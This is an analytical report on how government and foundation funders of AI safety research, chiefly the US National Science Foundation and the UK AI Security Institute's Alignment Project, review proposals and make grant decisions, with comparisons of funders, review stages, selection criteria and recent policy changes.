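# Expert panel review at government and foundation funders of AI safety research

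## How a research grant is decided, and who funds AI safety research

In expert panel review, several experts assess a set of research proposals, usually discuss them together, and give the funder a joint rating or recommendation. Public science agencies rely heavily on this method. Funders of AI safety research use it too, but at some foundations staff choose after hearing from reviewers, and at others a single grantmaker investigates a proposal and recommends it based on personal judgement.

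AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether through accident, misuse or aims their makers did not intend. A large part of it is alignment, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as finding ways to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects, and to keep them under human control. AISI is a government body that both does and funds research. Other branches of the field include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, and adversarial robustness, or resistance to deliberate attack. Both are among the aims of *AI Forge*, a programme set up by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic science outside medicine.

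Funders of AI safety research receive more proposals than they can fund. AISI's Alignment Project, a grant programme launched in July 2025, drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 of them, about one in thirteen. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a small online grant platform, lists a $1 million round on the site grantmaking.ai that funded 33 of 581 applications, about one in eighteen.

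The funder also learns late whether it chose well. Much safety research concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and UK AISI warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on later ones. NSF's now-archived call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, even required resilience to "unknown unknowns". Reviewers can tell whether an applicant is competent to do such work, but it can take years to learn whether the work mattered, and success may mean that an accident did not happen.

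According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, routinely report that staff capacity limits how much they give. The article may overstate the problem, since it is a recruiting piece, Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours (a careers-advice organisation), and the author used to work there. If the claim is even roughly right, it matters for the choice of review method, because a panel takes more expert time per batch of proposals than a single grantmaker does.

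### The path of a proposal

The grant process usually starts with a call, a public notice of what the funder wants, who may apply and by when. A funder can instead skip the call and practice active grantmaking, in which staff seek out people and design projects to fund. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, for example, finds most of its grants through its own research and leaves most proposals unanswered, according to Manifund. Researchers whom the staff overlook get no rejection letter and may never know that they were passed over.

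When a funder has issued a call for proposals, staff first check that each proposal follows the call's rules. At NSF, the programme officer does this, and can return a faulty proposal without review. The same employee picks the reviewers, weighs their advice and recommends an award or a refusal. Eligibility rules can also exclude a proposal before any official has read it. AI Forge, for example, accepts one abstract per university and evaluates only the first valid one it receives, so a researcher can be excluded because a colleague submitted first.

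Some funders then ask for an expression of interest, a short first-stage application, and invite full proposals only from the applicants they shortlist. This step can eliminate more applicants than any other. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 of its more than 800 applicants and funded 60, so more than nine in ten of its rejections came before the full-proposal stage. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), experts called Research Sponsors read the expressions of interest and later help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. The formal panel reviews proposals only from applicants the sponsors have shortlisted.

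The next step is external written review, in which experts outside the funder each assess the proposal alone. NSF calls this "ad hoc" review. A single reviewer can't stop a proposal at NSF, but several low reviews can, because they allow the programme officer to triage it, which means deciding it on the written reviews without a panel discussion. NSF used to ask for at least three reviews. In a staff memo of 1 December, NSF (2025) lowered the minimum to two, let a member of staff write one of them when outside reviewers fail to deliver, and extended triage to awards as well as refusals.

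If the funder convenes a panel, the panel discusses the remaining proposals. Panellists at NSF and AISI can recommend against a proposal but cannot reject it. At NSF, the proposal then returns to the programme officer, who has considerable discretion. NSF tells applicants that all "excellent" scores are neither required for funding nor a guarantee of it. The programme officer also considers what NSF already funds, whether a risky idea might transform its field, and whether a new area needs more researchers. In practice, a proposal is unlikely to be funded if the programme officer is unconvinced, even if the panel liked it.

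Someone more senior gives final approval. NSF's division director approves or rejects the recommendation, then a grants officer in a separate division reviews the business, financial and policy aspects. Only the grants officer may commit NSF's money. When the money is private, the donor makes the final decision and can refuse to pay even after a recommendation is published. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for the technology founders Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, published its recommendations on 30 September 2026. Manifund reports that SFF withdrew one of them three days later because of the applicant's public statements, and that the two donors declined to pay the part still outstanding.

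### Advice, combination and decision

A funder can separately choose who gives advice, how to combine that advice, and who makes the final decision. People commonly sort funders into "panel" and "discretionary" ones, but these labels don't distinguish between the three choices.

Funders can confuse advising on grants with deciding them. In 2026 the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds asked a group of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The opinions could be positive, negative or abstaining, and were not binding. The company later had to correct its earlier communications, which had described the group as able to approve or veto grants.

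The way a funder combines reviewers' advice gets the least attention, but it can change who wins. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 5. The first proposal gets 5, 5 and 1, an average of about 3.7, and the second gets 4, 4 and 4. A funder that ranks proposals by average score would fund the second. A funder with a champion rule, under which one reviewer's strong backing is enough, would fund the first. Other funders use no arithmetic. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, tells applicants that its staff and external reviewers will evaluate proposals "holistically".

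The panel seldom makes the funding decision, even at funders known for their panels. NSF's panels advise a programme officer. UK AISI's panel makes recommendations to a Selection Board, and *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allows each of the programme's co-funders to score applications by its own criteria. AI Forge is closer to the popular picture of a panel, because its Governing Council picks the abstracts that go forward, hears the teams present at a Pitch Day and makes the final selection. The nonprofit that administers the programme then negotiates the contracts.

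A discretionary grantmaker investigates a proposal and recommends funding on their own judgement, without a panel vote. Few can approve a grant alone. 80,000 Hours says grantmakers decide "usually with approval from senior staff", and warns newcomers that the donors behind a fund may override them. At Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was called until 2025, the investigator wrote up the case for a grant, and senior leadership discussed it with them and decided, often within a week or two. Coefficient Giving still separates conditional approval from formal approval, then recommends the grant to a separate funding entity or partner, which pays it.

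It is harder to say how much this second person adds. Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes a rule under which approvers guard against bad mistakes more than they form a second opinion. For up to 40% of a programme officer's grantmaking, senior staff need not be persuaded that a grant is a good idea, as long as they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. For up to another 10%, only basic checks against risk to the organisation apply. Coefficient uses the word "discretionary" only for this last 10%, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

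Something similar probably holds at NSF, where a division director relies on the programme officer's analysis of the file. In this respect, NSF's programme officer resembles Coefficient's investigator, as each builds the case that a superior then approves. For most proposals, the NSF officer must first obtain reviews from outside experts, and the applicant receives copies with the reviewers' identities removed. Coefficient's investigator may consult outside experts but doesn't have to.

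Some funders let individuals award smaller sums on their own. SFF gives about 40 "Speculators" budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve fast grants between rounds. Manifund's "regrantors" also decide on grants independently. At Lightcone Commons, a funding round that opened in 2026, invited grantors can commit money immediately and reclaim it from the next round.

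### The main funders

The table compares the main funders on these features. The sum for the Alignment Project comes from UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and the budget cap comes from AI Forge. Manifund, which is also one of the funders in the table, compiled the other sums from the funders' grant lists and announcements.

| Funder | Who advises | How the advice is combined | Who decides | Sums for AI safety |
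|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Outside experts, in writing or on a panel | Programme officer weighs the reviews | Division director; a grants officer commits the money | Dedicated programme archived |
| AI Forge | Governing Council | Council compares abstracts, then pitches | Governing Council | Up to $1.5m a project in the first cycle |
| UK AISI (Alignment Project) | Research Sponsors, then a separate panel | Panel makes a recommendation | Selection Board | Over £27m in the first round, opened 2025 |
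| Schmidt Sciences | Staff and outside reviewers | Holistic judgement | The foundation | Over $10m (2025) |
| Coefficient Giving | Staff investigator | Investigator's write-up | Senior leadership, then a funding entity or partner | $409m (2025); about $1bn planned (2026) |
| Longview Philanthropy | Staff | Staff recommendation | Mostly the donors it advises | Over $60m (2025) |
| SFF | Part-time recommenders, twelve in 2026 | The "S-Process", its procedure for turning their judgements into sums | Tallinn and Moskovitz | $34m (2025); $63m recommended (2026 main round) |
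| Lightcone Commons | Part-time evaluators, fifteen in November 2026 | A process modelled on SFF's | Its donors | About $45m expected (first round, 2026) |
| Manifund | The regrantor's own inquiries | None needed | Regrantor or individual donor | $5.9m (2025); $7m (2026, to 1 November) |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Some are recommendations and others are awards, and money that passes from one funder to another can be counted twice. Schmidt Sciences, for example, is one of the Alignment Project's backers. The Coefficient figure depends on what is counted. Manifund reached $409 million by adding the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, while Coefficient itself gave $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. The $1 billion for 2026 is planned spending, which 80,000 Hours describes as going to AI safety and Manifund describes as going to catastrophic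 risks, a wider category.

The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. By 1 November it had published neither a list of these grants nor a way to apply, so it does not fit in the table.

Even allowing for large errors in the figures, most philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025 went out on the recommendation of staff who had looked for the projects themselves. Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 giving that Manifund lists, which excludes government programmes such as AISI's. Longview and Macroscopic, which like Coefficient find most of their grants through their own research, bring the share to nearly 90%. Government panels have meanwhile become scarcer. AISI has closed the Alignment Project to applications and thinks it unlikely that it will run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects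 to offer other academic grants. AI Forge was still taking abstracts in early November, but only from US universities.

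## The case for outside peer review, as the US National Science Foundation practises it

At NSF, outside experts advise on proposals and staff decide which to fund, a process the agency calls merit review. The National Science Board (2005), which makes NSF's policy, described it as the cornerstone of the agency's work. The Board later had a commission re-examine the process and published the results on 17 December 2025 as *Merit Review for a Changing Landscape*. In its summary of that report, the National Science Board (2025) concluded that a competitive process relying on expert review is "the best method to award funds".

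The claim that NSF's process is the "best" is hard to prove. Dan Reed, a former chair of the Board, writes in *Merit Review* (2025) that the commission spent three years analysing a decade of proposals and their outcomes. One agency's records can show where its process goes wrong, but not what a different process would have done with the same money. Faherty (2026) argues in *New Science's Report on the NSF* that there is a more basic obstacle, which is that science has no rigorous and widely accepted measure of the quality of its output, so nobody can properly judge most proposed reforms of NSF either. Faherty acknowledges NSF's reputation as a well-run agency, but faults it for favouring overly conservative research and burdening scientists with bureaucracy.

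### Why NSF asks outsiders

Outside reviewers know things that the staff don't. A programme officer may understand a field well, but one AI safety proposal can combine a mathematical proof, a method for training a robot and a claim about how hospitals will use it. In its 2023 call for AI safety proposals, NSF told applicants that three to ten outside experts usually review a proposal, besides the programme officer. In 1996 NSF was receiving more than 170,000 reviews a year for about 30,000 new proposals, or nearly six for each.

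Outside reviewers are also less attached to the funder's own theories. AI safety researchers disagree about where the danger lies, and a funder that has settled on one account will tend to like proposals that share it. Reviewers have favourite theories too, but they work at many institutions, and few have a stake in whether the agency's strategy proves right. Reed makes a related point when he describes NSF's criteria as the modern form of a vision set out by Vannevar Bush, the engineer whose 1945 report led to the agency's creation. In that vision, the public pays for the "free play of free intellects" and gets national progress in the long run.

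The Association of American Universities (AAU) stresses fairness, pointing to the strict rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest that bind reviewers. NSF also lets applicants suggest experts who seem especially well qualified to review their proposal and name people they would prefer not to review it, though the programme officer does not have to follow these suggestions. After the decision, applicants receive an explanation of the outcome and the anonymised reviews. Rejected applicants can therefore see whether the reviewers misread the proposal, and can fix the problem before applying again.

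The last argument is that NSF spends public money, so it has to be able to explain why it chose one project over another. NSF (2025) quoted Wanda Ward, who chaired the Board's commission, as wanting portfolios that "show American taxpayers what they are getting for their investment". The agency bases its explanations on two criteria that every proposal has to satisfy. Intellectual Merit is the potential to advance knowledge, and Broader Impacts is the potential to benefit society. Under each criterion, reviewers consider how original the idea is, how well reasoned the plan is, how qualified the team is and whether the team has the resources it needs.

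In practice, the two criteria do not carry equal weight. When the Board surveyed NSF staff, 61% said they gave more weight to Intellectual Merit, 34% weighed the two equally and 5% gave more weight to Broader Impacts. While 96% found it clear how to assess Intellectual Merit, only 53% said the same of Broader Impacts. This is a problem for AI safety, where a technically modest project may still be worth funding because of the harm it could prevent, and that benefit is assessed under Broader Impacts. The Board recommends keeping both criteria, refining their definitions and renaming the second one "Societal Benefits".

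The Board wants NSF's programme officers, rather than reviewers, to have as much power as possible over awards and over the mix of projects they fund. It also wants NSF to build its portfolio at the level of the whole agency. These aims are in tension, because an officer who must fit an agency-wide plan has less freedom to back a particular proposal. In both cases, the Board defends peer review as expert advice that staff may depart from.

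### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF used this process in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, an AI safety programme it ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A learning-enabled system is any system that uses machine learning, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total.

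Applicants could propose projects of two sizes. A Foundation Project could cost up to $800,000 and last up to three years. A Synergy Project could cost up to $1.5 million and last up to four years, but the team had to run experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF expected to make up to five Foundation awards and up to four Synergy awards in each round.

Reviewers judged the proposals on the two standard criteria and on four more that NSF wrote for the programme: components, rationale, safety plan and validation. Each of the four matched a section that applicants had to include, and NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one. Consider a hypothetical proposal for a delivery robot that learns to avoid pedestrians:

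- **Components:** The applicant describes the parts of the robot that learn, such as its vision system, and explains why they suit the task.
- **Rationale:** The applicant explains in plain language what safety means for the robot as a whole and why it matters. The definition can be mathematical, such as a limit on the probability of a collision, or it can rest on measurements.
- **Safety plan:** The applicant lists the conditions under which the robot should be safe, such as dry pavements and walking speed. The plan must also include a technique, at least partly automated or interactive, for establishing how safe the robot is.
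- **Validation:** The applicant explains how the team will test these techniques through simulation, prototypes and work on a real robot, which may be a scaled-down one.

NSF would not fund projects that applied existing machine-learning methods, or studied learning-enabled systems, without also addressing safety. It also excluded work that improved safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on ordinary measures, such as accuracy. Otherwise, almost anyone with a more accurate image classifier could have presented it as safety research. Research on securing systems against adversaries was excluded too. This presumably ruled out much of the work on jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a language model into ignoring its safeguards.

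NSF ran the review and decided on individual awards, while its philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, could only observe. They could read the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews, but not the reviewers' names. NSF also barred the partners' employees from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support.

The arrangement was unusual for Open Philanthropy, whose own staff normally investigated a grant and made the case for it. It gave up that control in exchange for a panel of specialists and access to university researchers who already knew how to apply to NSF. The partners may still have influenced the programme before any proposal arrived, since NSF described the programme's objective as building on the three organisations' joint goals. Reviewers can compare proposals independently of a funder's theories, but they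 still have to apply the criteria in the call.

### What the programme funded

In the first round, NSF made 11 awards worth $10.9 million, slightly more than the nine awards and $10 million it had planned for the year. The awards averaged just under $1 million. Because Foundation Projects were limited to $800,000, at least three of the 11 must have been Synergy Projects. The original plan left about $9 million for the second round.

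Most of the first-round projects were about machines that act in the physical world or the methods such machines use to learn. Five dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous systems. University of Virginia researchers, for example, set out to test self-driving vehicle software in rare but realistic scenarios that might make it fail. A Princeton team planned a monitor that would track a robot's actions and intervene when necessary. Three more dealt with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, or with systems that adapt to unfamiliar surroundings. Another, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, aimed to detect data unlike anything in a system's training.

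Only two of the 11 projects focused on generative AI. Harvard researchers proposed mathematical assurances that such systems would behave as intended. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned algorithms to check and enforce safety constraints as a model generates its output. NSF had also invited work on interpreting the internal logic of trained models, but none of the 11 project summaries mentions such work.

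The criteria may explain part of this pattern. Engineers have long had precise definitions of safety for a robot (it must not hit anyone) or a power grid (the voltage must stay within limits), but nobody has an equally precise definition of a harmless answer from a chatbot. A researcher who wanted to study whether a language model conceals its aims would have struggled to state the conditions under which the model is safe, or to offer a technique to establish how safe it is.

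The call did leave some room for such work. NSF accepted definitions of safety based on measurement as well as mathematics, and the failures it said developers must prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", one of the main worries of alignment researchers. A defender of the criteria could add that a young field needs this discipline. NSF said it wanted developers to be able to explain, with rigorous evidence, why a system is safe to deploy in unpredictable conditions. Many promising ideas in AI safety could not yet meet that standard, but it is fair to ask their proponents how they would meet it.

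The pool of applicants may have affected which work NSF funded as much as the criteria did. NSF published the call in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, when few university groups had a record of safety work on large language models. Groups in control engineering and robotics had been proving safety properties of machines for decades. Without seeing the rejected proposals, an outsider can't tell whether reviewers turned down work on language models or received very little of it.

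### The changes of December 2025

NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), the staff memo of 1 December, loosened several of the agency's rules on review. NSF said that a 43-day government shutdown had left it with cancelled panels and a large backlog of unreviewed proposals, that its workforce had shrunk significantly, and that it had to commit as much as possible of its 2026 budget by 30 September 2026. It added that outside experts were overloaded, so collecting three reviews for a proposal could take too long.

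Programme officers used to need a written justification to use fewer than three reviews. They now need only two reviews, with no justification, though the summary of a panel discussion doesn't count as one of them. NSF allows a staff member to replace an outside reviewer only in "rare circumstances", and the staff member must know the subject and have no conflict of interest.

That employee can be the programme officer handling the proposal. Awards no longer need a panel discussion either, so one official could apparently choose the only outside reviewer, write the second review, skip the panel and recommend the award. NSF does not encourage this, and someone more senior must still approve the recommendation, but the old rules would have required a written exception.

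NSF also took away panellists' right to ask for discussion of a proposal that the programme officer had triaged. That right had given them a chance to rescue an idea that the written reviewers had missed. NSF told officers that most panel summaries should run to three to five sentences, covering the reasons for the recommendation and any significant disagreement. It also dropped the requirement for outside review of conferences and workshops costing up to $200,000. The previous limit was $100,000 and applied only to conferences.

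Critics replied that NSF might become worse at picking the best proposals and that the changes could be politically motivated, according to *The Week of Dec 22 2025* (2025), a science policy newsletter from the American Institute of Physics. In *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, the Consortium of Social Science Associations pointed out a conflict with the Board's report, which came out two weeks after the memo. The Board wants more detailed reviews, especially on Broader Impacts, while NSF was shortening its panel summaries.

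NSF argues that it changed the procedure without changing the principles. In the memo, it promises that external review "will not be replaced or removed", and it traces each change to an August 2025 survey of its own staff. Luo and Berkowitz, the heads of NSF's directorate for mathematics and physical sciences, made a similar case to researchers in *A message from NSF MPS leadership on reorganization and merit review changes*. They wrote that the criteria would stay the same, programme officers would gain flexibility, and researchers would spend less time on paperwork.

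The criteria are the same, but the changes weaken some of the arguments for using outsiders. With two reviewers, a proposal that spans several specialisms is less likely to reach someone who understands each of them, and the result depends more on who happens to review it. The shorter summaries probably harm applicants less than the critics fear, because applicants still receive the individual reviews. But they lose the fuller account of how the panel settled its disagreements, which is often what a rejected applicant most needs to know.

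These changes may affect AI safety more than larger fields. NSF has had difficulty recruiting reviewers for small research communities and rapidly developing technologies, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. AI safety is a small, fast-moving field, so the "rare" case in which a staff member writes one of the two reviews could be more common there.

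It is also unclear how much time the changes saved. Even with lighter review, NSF had not returned to its usual pace by 21 September 2026, nine days before the end of the financial year. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that it was still more than a billion dollars behind on grants that day. The delay might have been worse under the old rules, and review is only one of the steps that can hold up a grant.

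### Executive Order 14332 and the final signature

President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking", on 7 August 2025. It relies mainly on a "senior appointee" to oversee an agency's grants. The term includes presidential appointees and non-career senior executives (Seger 2025, *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*). Seger, writing for FASEB, called the order an attempt to subvert peer review and give the executive branch more influence over which projects are funded or terminated. The AAU objected that letting political appointees override merit review undermines its scientific objectivity.

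In the December memo, NSF told staff that, to comply with the order, its Chief Science Officer must sign off on awards for conferences and workshops before they go to the grants officers. The division director must agree first. The memo describes this sign-off as "still required", which suggests that NSF was already applying it to other awards.

An extra signature does not prove political selection. When NSF reorganised around the same time, it put career staff in charge of its directorates and made them responsible for grant decisions, according to the American Educational Research Association's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria*. The assistant directors kept only an advisory role.

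The order does, however, expose a weakness in the case for peer review. Because NSF's reviewers only advise, an official who overrules them breaks no rule. The system has relied on officials to depart from the advice only for scientific reasons or to balance the portfolio. If the person who makes the final decision has other priorities, even careful reviews can have little effect on who gets the money.

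In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed going further. Its draft rule for all federal agencies would give political appointees the power to approve grants and let agencies terminate active ones at any time based on their priorities, according to van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. NSF drafted matching changes to its own rules, then removed them in the autumn after receiving more than 3,200 comments on its draft. It will reconsider once OMB issues a final rule. Knott (2026) reported in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* that Congress has barred OMB from further action on the rule until 11 December.

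NSF's revised draft remains controversial for other reasons. McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, reports that research organisations expect the draft's limits on foreign partnerships to discourage useful collaborations. It is also uncertain who will lead NSF through these decisions, since it has no confirmed director and its acting head leaves at the end of the year. In November, a Senate committee cancelled its vote on the president's nominee, Jim O'Neill, after its chair came out against him, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026).

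### What NSF now offers for AI safety

NSF has archived Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and its current programme in this area is AI Forge, which treats AI safety as a matter of national security. To set the agenda, NSF and DARPA brought together representatives of leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. This produced a list of 15 research challenges, which the programme will revisit every six months.

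The challenges fall into three areas: interpretability, adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack) and AI control. Control here means tools that can give strong, verifiable evidence that a model's behaviour stays within bounds, and groundwork for keeping more capable systems under human control. The earlier programme had a different scope. NSF excluded adversarial robustness in 2023, and interpretability did not appear in the first-round summaries.

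AI Forge also separates funders from judges less than NSF did in 2023, when Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could watch the review but had no vote. In AI Forge, representatives of universities, industry and government sit in a forum that funds, guides and manages the projects. The companies can offer computing power and access to advanced models that universities lack, and people who run such models may be good judges of which problems matter. But some of the organisations that will use the research, or whose products it will examine, now help choose it.

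A safety researcher whose work does not fit those challenges can apply to NSF's general programmes. In August 2026 NSF released 12 calls worth more than $1.5 billion for foundational research across science and engineering. None of that money is set aside for AI safety, so safety proposals would presumably have to compete with others in their discipline.

Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, calls merit review "the gold standard of grantmaking" but says NSF will also try alternatives. Stone, who is performing the director's duties, plans to test "Golden Tickets", a form of champion rule for exceptional proposals that a panel might not agree on. NSF will also try distributed review, which usually means that applicants assess one another's proposals, to decide faster and with less administration.

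## The case for a panel inside a safety institute, as at the UK AI Security Institute

NSF uses outside experts partly because its staff can't know every field its proposals touch. AISI is better placed to judge alignment research. According to UK AISI, it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it also does alignment research. Its experts wrote the research questions for the Alignment Project and, as Research Sponsors, shortlisted and coached applicants. A separate panel judged the finished proposals.

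The case for this design is that expertise and impartiality are hard to find in the same person. In a small field, the people who understand a proposal best often know the applicant or have strong views on the approach. After a month of helping to write the proposal, they will probably also want it to succeed. AISI tried to get both qualities by having some people help improve proposals and others judge them.

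### Experts who set the questions

AISI published a research agenda with its call for proposals. The agenda covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them (AI control) and how to design systems that don't attempt them (alignment). AISI broke these problems into questions for particular disciplines, so that an economist or a cognitive scientist could easily find the questions they knew how to work on.

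In a post for alignment researchers, AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. A funder needs its own experts to do this, because an official without a background in the field can ask researchers what matters but will mostly hear what they already believe. A modest sum could achieve a lot in the neglected areas if AISI's staff chose them well, but a mistake would affect the whole round, because every proposal had to fit the programme's objectives.

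AISI also acknowledged that its agenda covered some topics in more detail because its own teams or their collaborators had focused on them. Its example was scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to check unaided. One approach is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had contributed to the theory of debate, according to Resolution, a nonprofit he has since co-founded.

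AISI also appointed seven outside advisers to guide the project. Two of them, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised it in statements published by AISI for seeking provable guarantees of alignment. The other five included a psychologist and the head of a machine-learning department, so the advisers were not all theorists.

Applicants didn't have to choose a topic from the agenda. AISI told them that topics described in more detail weren't necessarily more important, and pointed them to other lists of topics by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Even so, it is easier to write a convincing proposal on a topic the funder has already divided into subproblems.

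### The expression of interest

The call opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. Applicants had 500 words to describe the problem and their solution, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 to justify the budget. They could also list five relevant pieces of earlier work. UK AISI suggested using the first 500 words to explain what the problem was, why it mattered, how the project would solve it and what was new about the approach, which left very little space for an unfamiliar mathematical idea.

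AISI first checked that applicants were eligible and ran background checks on their organisations. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, which ruled out most PhD students as leads. Independent researchers could apply, and AISI said it would usually find an organisation to hold their grant.

Eligible applications then went to the Research Sponsors, who judged them on five criteria. The table applies these criteria to a mathematician's hypothetical proposal to prove that the honest side wins a debate between two AI systems, even when the judge is much less capable than either.

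| Criterion | What AISI looked for | The debate proof |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the programme's objectives | Strong, since debate is on the agenda |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives and methods, and a realistic plan for the time and budget | Doubtful, since nobody can schedule a proof |
| Innovation | A new approach that goes beyond incremental improvement | Strong, if the method of proof is new |
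| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route to practical use | Doubtful, since the theorem may assume an idealised judge |
| Capacity | A team with the expertise and track record to deliver, and a reasonable budget | Strong in mathematics, untested in AI |

### Whether an all-must-pass rule suits speculative theory

UK AISI says a proposal had to pass all five criteria to succeed. Under this rule, an excellent idea can't make up for a doubtful timetable. NSF's programme officers have more freedom to weigh a proposal's strengths against its weaknesses.

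The rule favours proposals with no obvious weakness. Suppose the mathematician's proposal has a 95% chance of passing each of four criteria but only a 30% chance of passing actionability. If the five judgements are independent, its chance of passing them all is about 24%. A more even proposal, with an 82% chance on each criterion, would pass all five about 37% of the time, even though the average chance per criterion is the same for both.

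How much this matters depends on what AISI required for a pass on actionability. It accepted research papers as deliverables, so a theorist did not have to build anything. It also told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiments, or between immediate and long-term results. A theorist could therefore have passed by promising a paper and explaining who would use the result.

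AISI also described the criteria less strictly when asked which were most decisive for the shortlist, replying that it evaluated expressions of interest "holistically". This is hard to reconcile with the must-pass rule, unless the sponsors formed an overall view and left the strict test to the panel. In the same answer, AISI said that the proposals most likely to be shortlisted would clearly show relevance, feasibility and practical impact. Speculative theory tends to be weakest on two of those three.

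AISI did fund some theoretical work. It funded the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, to apply mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to AI. They plan to model how a system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences, and to study what an AI system should remember and deliberately forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This could make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce, and perhaps to steer training towards a safer one.

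These examples don't settle the matter, because UK AISI picked them to illustrate the range of its portfolio and they come from professors at leading universities, who can easily show they can deliver. The rule is probably harder on a little-known theorist, whose reputation can't reassure a reviewer who doubts the plan. AISI said it welcomed people who had never considered alignment before, but warned that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field.

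It would be fairer to judge the actionability of theoretical work by what people could do with the result if the proof succeeded. The proof's chance of success belongs under feasibility. Otherwise a reviewer can count the same doubt twice, and if a proposal must pass every criterion, either count is enough to reject it.

### Working with a Research Sponsor

AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a sponsor based on the proposal's subject. Under the published timetable, they had four weeks to work together, from 17 September to 15 October, though AISI elsewhere described three weeks as typical. The sponsor could help narrow the research question, comment on the methods and risks, and bring the budget into line with the work. The sponsor also checked that the full proposal met the project's standards before the applicant submitted it.

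This help matters most to newcomers. An economist may have a useful idea about AI incentives but not know which version of the problem is unsolved, or what evidence would persuade an alignment researcher. At NSF, they might learn this from the reviews after a rejection, and would then have to apply again. A sponsor at AISI can explain it while the applicant can still change the proposal.

Only shortlisted applicants got this help. AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so most of the roughly 700 people it turned down at the first stage would have had to guess what to change before reapplying.

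Coaching can also hide an applicant's weaknesses. Someone with a good sponsor may submit a plan they could not have written alone, and the panel may overrate their ability to carry it out. AISI reduces this risk by keeping the sponsor involved after the award, usually through monthly calls.

Protecting applicants from a sponsor's own preferences is harder. Sponsors helped shortlist applicants and then advised them, so an applicant who disagreed with the advice had little reason to resist it. A sponsor who favours debate, for example, could push a proposal towards debate without meaning any harm. Applicants could write to the project's mailbox with concerns about their sponsor, but that meant complaining to the organisation that would decide on their grant.

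### What the panel can and can't correct

AISI kept sponsors off the panel that assessed the full proposals and advised the Selection Board. This was to avoid "advocacy bias", the tendency to argue for a project one has helped to shape. AISI also did not let sponsors tell applicants the outcome.

Without this rule, sponsors would be judging their own work, and the other panellists might defer to the person who knew the proposal best. The drawback is that the sponsor is often the person best able to answer the panel's questions. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, lets its investigators discuss a grant with the people who approve it.

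The panel can reject a proposal that a sponsor overrated, but it never sees the ones that the sponsors undervalued. This matters because UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the first round.

| Stage | Proposals considered | Proposals that passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | 800+ | 101 | About 13% |
| Full proposal | 101 | 60 | About 59% |
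| Whole process | 800+ | 60 | About 7.5% |

The stage that removed the most applicants was meant to be the quickest. AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline, but allowed three to five weeks to assess the full proposals. Sponsors could have started reading before the deadline, since applications were open for six weeks, but a week is still a short time to finish judging more than 800 proposals.

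If 80 of the 800 ideas deserved funding and the sponsors recognised three-quarters of them, even a perfect panel would miss the other 20 because it would never see them.

A quick first look is defensible for clear rejections, but not for borderline ones. An open call that invites newcomers will attract many proposals that have little to do with alignment, and an expert can probably reject those in minutes. The short form also saved about 700 unsuccessful applicants from writing a full proposal and a detailed budget. AISI could estimate how many good ideas it loses by sending the panel a random sample of rejected expressions of interest, mixed in with the shortlisted ones.

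AISI promised that the panel would be independent of the Research Sponsors, but this did not guarantee independence from AISI itself. If the panellists shared the institute's view of which problems mattered, they would be unlikely to notice a bias in its agenda.

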